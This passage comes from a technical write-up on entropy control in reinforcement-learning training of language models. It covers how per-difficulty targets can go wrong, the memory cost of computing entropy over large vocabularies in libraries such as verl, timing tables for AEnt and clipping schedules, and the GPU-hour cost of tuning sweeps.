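Short pilot runs can measure initial entropy, how fast it falls and which coefficients make it explode, but they are less suited to choosing the target entropy. Cui and colleagues' forecast from 36 steps predicts where a run without entropy control will end, and its constants must be refitted for each model and dataset. Pilots that compare several targets are also unreliable because low entropy tends to help early in training and high entropy later. Judging a pilot on early reward would have ruled out Chen and colleagues' schedules, whose advantage appeared in pass@k before pass@1, so pass@k is the better measure for a pilot.

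None of this helps if some questions in the batch need more entropy and others need less, but the controller measures only the average. Suppose a fifth of the questions are hard, the easy ones have settled at 0.1 nats, and the target is 0.24. To hold the average, the hard questions must reach 0.80 nats. Once the model has mastered half of them and those have also settled at 0.1, the remaining tenth must reach 1.5. AER is vulnerable to this because it directs the bonus at hard questions but adjusts it using the average entropy of the whole batch. As the model improves, the controller pushes entropy higher on the few questions the model still fails. Shared parameters will spread some of the effect to the easy questions, but it is safer to record entropy separately for each band of difficulty and each subject, and to set a target for each.

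## How much extra computation does entropy-based scheduling need?

Entropy-based scheduling requires measuring entropy, which takes little computation. An entropy bonus also requires computing gradients through that measurement. Some methods use more computation because they generate extra responses or discard ones the model has already written. Finding a target or coefficient that works may take several training runs, which can use more computation than everything else combined.

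### Five gigabytes of logits

With 8,192 positions and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, a model's output layer produces 1.24 billion logits. At four bytes each, they take up

$$8{,}192\times151{,}936\times4\ \text{bytes}\approx4.98\ \text{GB}$$

before training computes any gradients. Exact entropy also requires the probabilities. Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Performance Tuning Guide*, written for users of verl, put the total at about seven bytes per logit, or 8.7 GB in this example. For comparison, *Efficient RL Training*, an article on memory use in verl, gives a peak of about 48 GB per GPU for training one model across eight GPUs.

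Computing entropy takes little arithmetic. A forward pass through a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 billion operations per token, while the entropy of one next-token distribution takes roughly a million. The difficulty is memory use, which can be reduced in several ways.

The simplest is to work in chunks. Sheng and Zheng describe a setting that processes, for example, 2,048 positions at a time, which shrinks the temporary arrays in this example to a quarter of their size. Chunking loses no accuracy, because the entropy at each position depends only on the logits there. The source code of verl uses the same formula with and without chunks:

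$$H_t=\log\sum_v e^{z_v}-\sum_v\pi_v z_v$$

The function first converts each chunk of logits to 32-bit numbers, so chunking may be slightly more accurate when the logits are in a 16-bit format. But it starts from the complete matrix of logits, so the original 5 GB stay in memory. To avoid storing them, the output layer must also run in chunks. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes this for supervised fine-tuning, where peak memory then depends on the size of the chunk instead of the whole batch. The same approach for entropy would need 1.24 GB for a chunk of 2,048 positions.

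Recomputation saves memory but takes more time, because the software discards the intermediate results of the entropy calculation and calculates them again when computing gradients. The result is the same apart from possible rounding differences. verl's ordinary recomputation setting doesn't cover entropy, so Sheng and Zheng point users to a separate switch. They add that the chunking option works only in the forward pass, which makes recomputation more useful for an entropy bonus.

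Software can also skip the prompt, since only response tokens count towards policy entropy. Mantissagithub proposed this for the training library slime in 2026, in *perf(ppo): gather response/loss-mask rows before log-prob+entropy CE*. The test case had 205,280 positions and 76,032 vocabulary entries per GPU, so the logits alone took 62 GB, and the calculation ran out of memory on a 141 GB GPU. Peak memory was 47 GB with a quarter of the positions, as if the rest were prompt, and 12 GB with a sixteenth. In each case that fit in memory, the peak was three times the size of the remaining logits because the test included the backward pass. At that ratio, the 8,192-position example would need about 15 GB.

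Averaging $-\log\pi(y_t)$ over the sampled tokens is the least computationally demanding way to estimate entropy. It adds almost no computation because training already needs these log-probabilities, but it is noisier than calculating the entropy exactly. If every position had the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the typical error over 8,192 independent draws would be 0.008 nats, or 1% of the true entropy. That is accurate enough for a controller that tracks the batch average, but methods that rank single tokens still need the exact value.

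### Logging entropy and training on it

Logging exact entropy takes little extra computation because training already computes the logits to find the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. In *dp actor*, a module of verl, entropy is an optional output of the pass that computes these log-probabilities. The software goes over the logits once more, records one entropy value per position and frees the memory.

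An entropy bonus needs a gradient for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\frac{\partial H_t}{\partial z_v}=-\pi_v\,(\log\pi_v+H_t)$$

The software therefore has to keep all 151,936 probabilities at each position until the backward pass, or recompute them then.

The reward part of the loss also needs a gradient for every logit, but that gradient is simpler. Software can save memory by overwriting the logits as it goes, but a bonus interferes with this. HelloWorld686, a contributor to verl, found that one version of the library overwrote the logits before computing entropy, which broke the gradient of the bonus. Copying the logits first fixed the problem, but would take another 5 GB in the example above. To avoid such overhead, pbokc (2025) proposed code for the SkyRL library that tracks gradients through entropy only when the bonus is in use.

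The entropy bonus increases memory use more than training time. Its gradient is added to the reward's gradient at the logits, so a single backward pass carries both through the rest of the network. Controllers that adjust the temperature, the clipping range or the choice of responses use only the logged entropy value, so they don't require the extra gradient.

### What the timings show

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* gives the most direct timings of an entropy bonus. Its method, AEnt, computes the bonus over a reduced set of tokens. All figures are in GPU-hours, and the time per update excludes rollouts.

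| Model and method | Per update | Until GRPO's best score | Until the method's own best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 0.234 | 57 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fixed bonus | 0.253 | 49 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AEnt | 0.256 | 35 | 69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | 0.303 | 237 | 237 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fixed bonus | 0.316 | 215 | 238 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AEnt | 0.324 | 186 | 275 |

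The fixed bonus made updates 8% slower on the first model and 4% slower on the second. AEnt made them 9% and 7% slower, partly because its responses were longer. The reduced token set saves little computation because it still contains about 100,000 tokens per position, and selecting them also takes computation. AEnt selects them on the CPU to save GPU memory.

The number of updates affects total computation more than these few per cent of extra time per update. AEnt matched GRPO's best score with 39% and 22% fewer GPU-hours. It then kept improving, and reaching its own best score took 21% and 16% more GPU-hours than GRPO needed to reach its best. These totals are less reliable than the time per update, because they depend on when a noisy test score first crosses a threshold.

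For clipping rules, Chen and colleagues timed complete runs of 400 steps on eight H100 GPUs:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Change from GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Change from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17 h 24 min | – | 27 h 18 min | – |
| Clip-higher | 18 h 1 min | +3.5% | 29 h 47 min | +9.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 18 h 41 min | +7.4% | 26 h 15 min | −3.8% |
| Rise then fall | 18 h 36 min | +6.9% | 27 h 55 min | +2.3% |
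| Fall, rise, fall | 17 h 44 min | +1.9% | 26 h 30 min | −2.9% |
| Oscillatory decay | 18 h 14 min | +4.8% | 27 h 49 min | +1.9% |

Clip-higher only replaces one constant with another, so it adds no work per token, yet its runs took 3.5% and 9.1% longer than GRPO's. Differences of this size probably come from response length or the machines, so the timings can't isolate an overhead of a few per cent. The sample code suggests the overhead of the schedules is much smaller. For each sampled token, the code takes a log-probability that GRPO has already computed, converts it to a probability, and computes each clipping limit with one multiplication and one addition. Oscillatory decay also needs the average entropy of the batch.

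Liao and colleagues do not report how much computation their temperature scheduler adds, but it should be close to what logging requires, since the scheduler needs only the average entropy and one short formula per step.

Entrocraft, which discards some responses to steer entropy, may make each step faster. Li and colleagues say it needs about as much compute as standard RL or less, because only the accepted responses enter the gradient computation. They show that the number of accepted responses shrinks as the model improves, but they don't compare its running time with GRPO's. If rollouts took 60% of each step and updates took 40%, discarding half the responses would shorten the step by up to 20%. But generating the responses would take as long as before, and the model would learn from only half of them, so it might need more steps.

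### Rollouts can outweigh the controller

With the same invented 60–40 split, AEnt's 9% slowdown of the update adds less than 4% to the time for the whole step. Responses that are 10% longer would add roughly 10%, because they slow both parts of the step. A controller's effect on response length can therefore matter more than the computation it uses. For example, AEnt's adaptive coefficient prevented the growth in response length seen with a constant one, which may well have saved more computation than the controller used.

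Low entropy can also increase the number of rollouts that training needs. *DAPO* discards questions whose responses all earn the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full, which Liao and colleagues criticise as wasteful. If 60% of questions give mixed rewards, DAPO generates 1.7 times as many rollouts as it trains on. If a loss of variety cuts that share to 30%, the ratio rises to 3.3. Preserving variety in rewards would reduce this waste.

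Measuring entropy on a fixed set of questions, which avoids the distortion from filtering, also requires slightly more rollouts. If a run samples eight responses to each of 512 questions per step, sampling one response to each of 1,000 fixed questions every ten steps would add 2.4% to the number of rollouts.

### The price of finding a setting

Tuning multiplies the cost of the whole run. Chen and colleagues' GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 139 GPU-hours. Suppose a fixed bonus adds 8% to that and an adaptive one adds 9%, as in the AEnt updates for the smaller maths model. This overstates the overhead, since those percentages apply only to updates. An engineer could then choose among the following plans:

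| Plan | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| One run without entropy control | 139 |
| One adaptive run with a default target | 152 |
| Five fixed coefficients, all run to the end | 752 |
| Five fixed coefficients, four stopped after a quarter of the run | 301 |
| Adaptive runs with three different targets | 455 |
| Adaptive runs with eight different targets | 1,214 |

If the default target works, the adaptive run saves 600 GPU-hours compared with the full sweep, while the adaptive coefficient uses one to two GPU-hours more than a fixed one. The sweep might also fail to find a good coefficient, as happened when the Skywork team tried five fixed values. But the saving disappears if the target needs its own sweep. Zhang and colleagues tried eight target fractions for AER, which would take more GPU-hours than trying five coefficients, given the per-run figures above.

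Adaptive methods can also have more settings to tune. AEnt has a lower and upper entropy limit, a starting coefficient, a step size, two limits on the coefficient, a start time for the controller and the share of the vocabulary to drop. All eight differ between its two main experiments. For example, the starting coefficient is 0.002 in one and 0.0003 in the other, and the entropy range is 0.15 to 0.24 in one and 0.35 to 0.62 in the other. The timings above don't include any time spent searching for these values.

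Repeating runs to average out random variation further increases the computation needed. Liao and colleagues ran each experiment three times, at about 96 GPU-hours per run for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 288 for the 7-billion one. Comparing four training methods on the smaller model therefore took about 1,150 GPU-hours, not counting their trials of other end points for annealing. For Entrocraft, Li and colleagues report training on about 10,000 samples an hour on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, comparing three entropy schedules over 400,000 samples each takes about 960 GPU-hours.

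Stopping bad runs early can reduce this extra computation, and it works well for coefficients that make entropy explode quickly. It is riskier for coefficients that are too small, because low-entropy runs tend to score better early in training.
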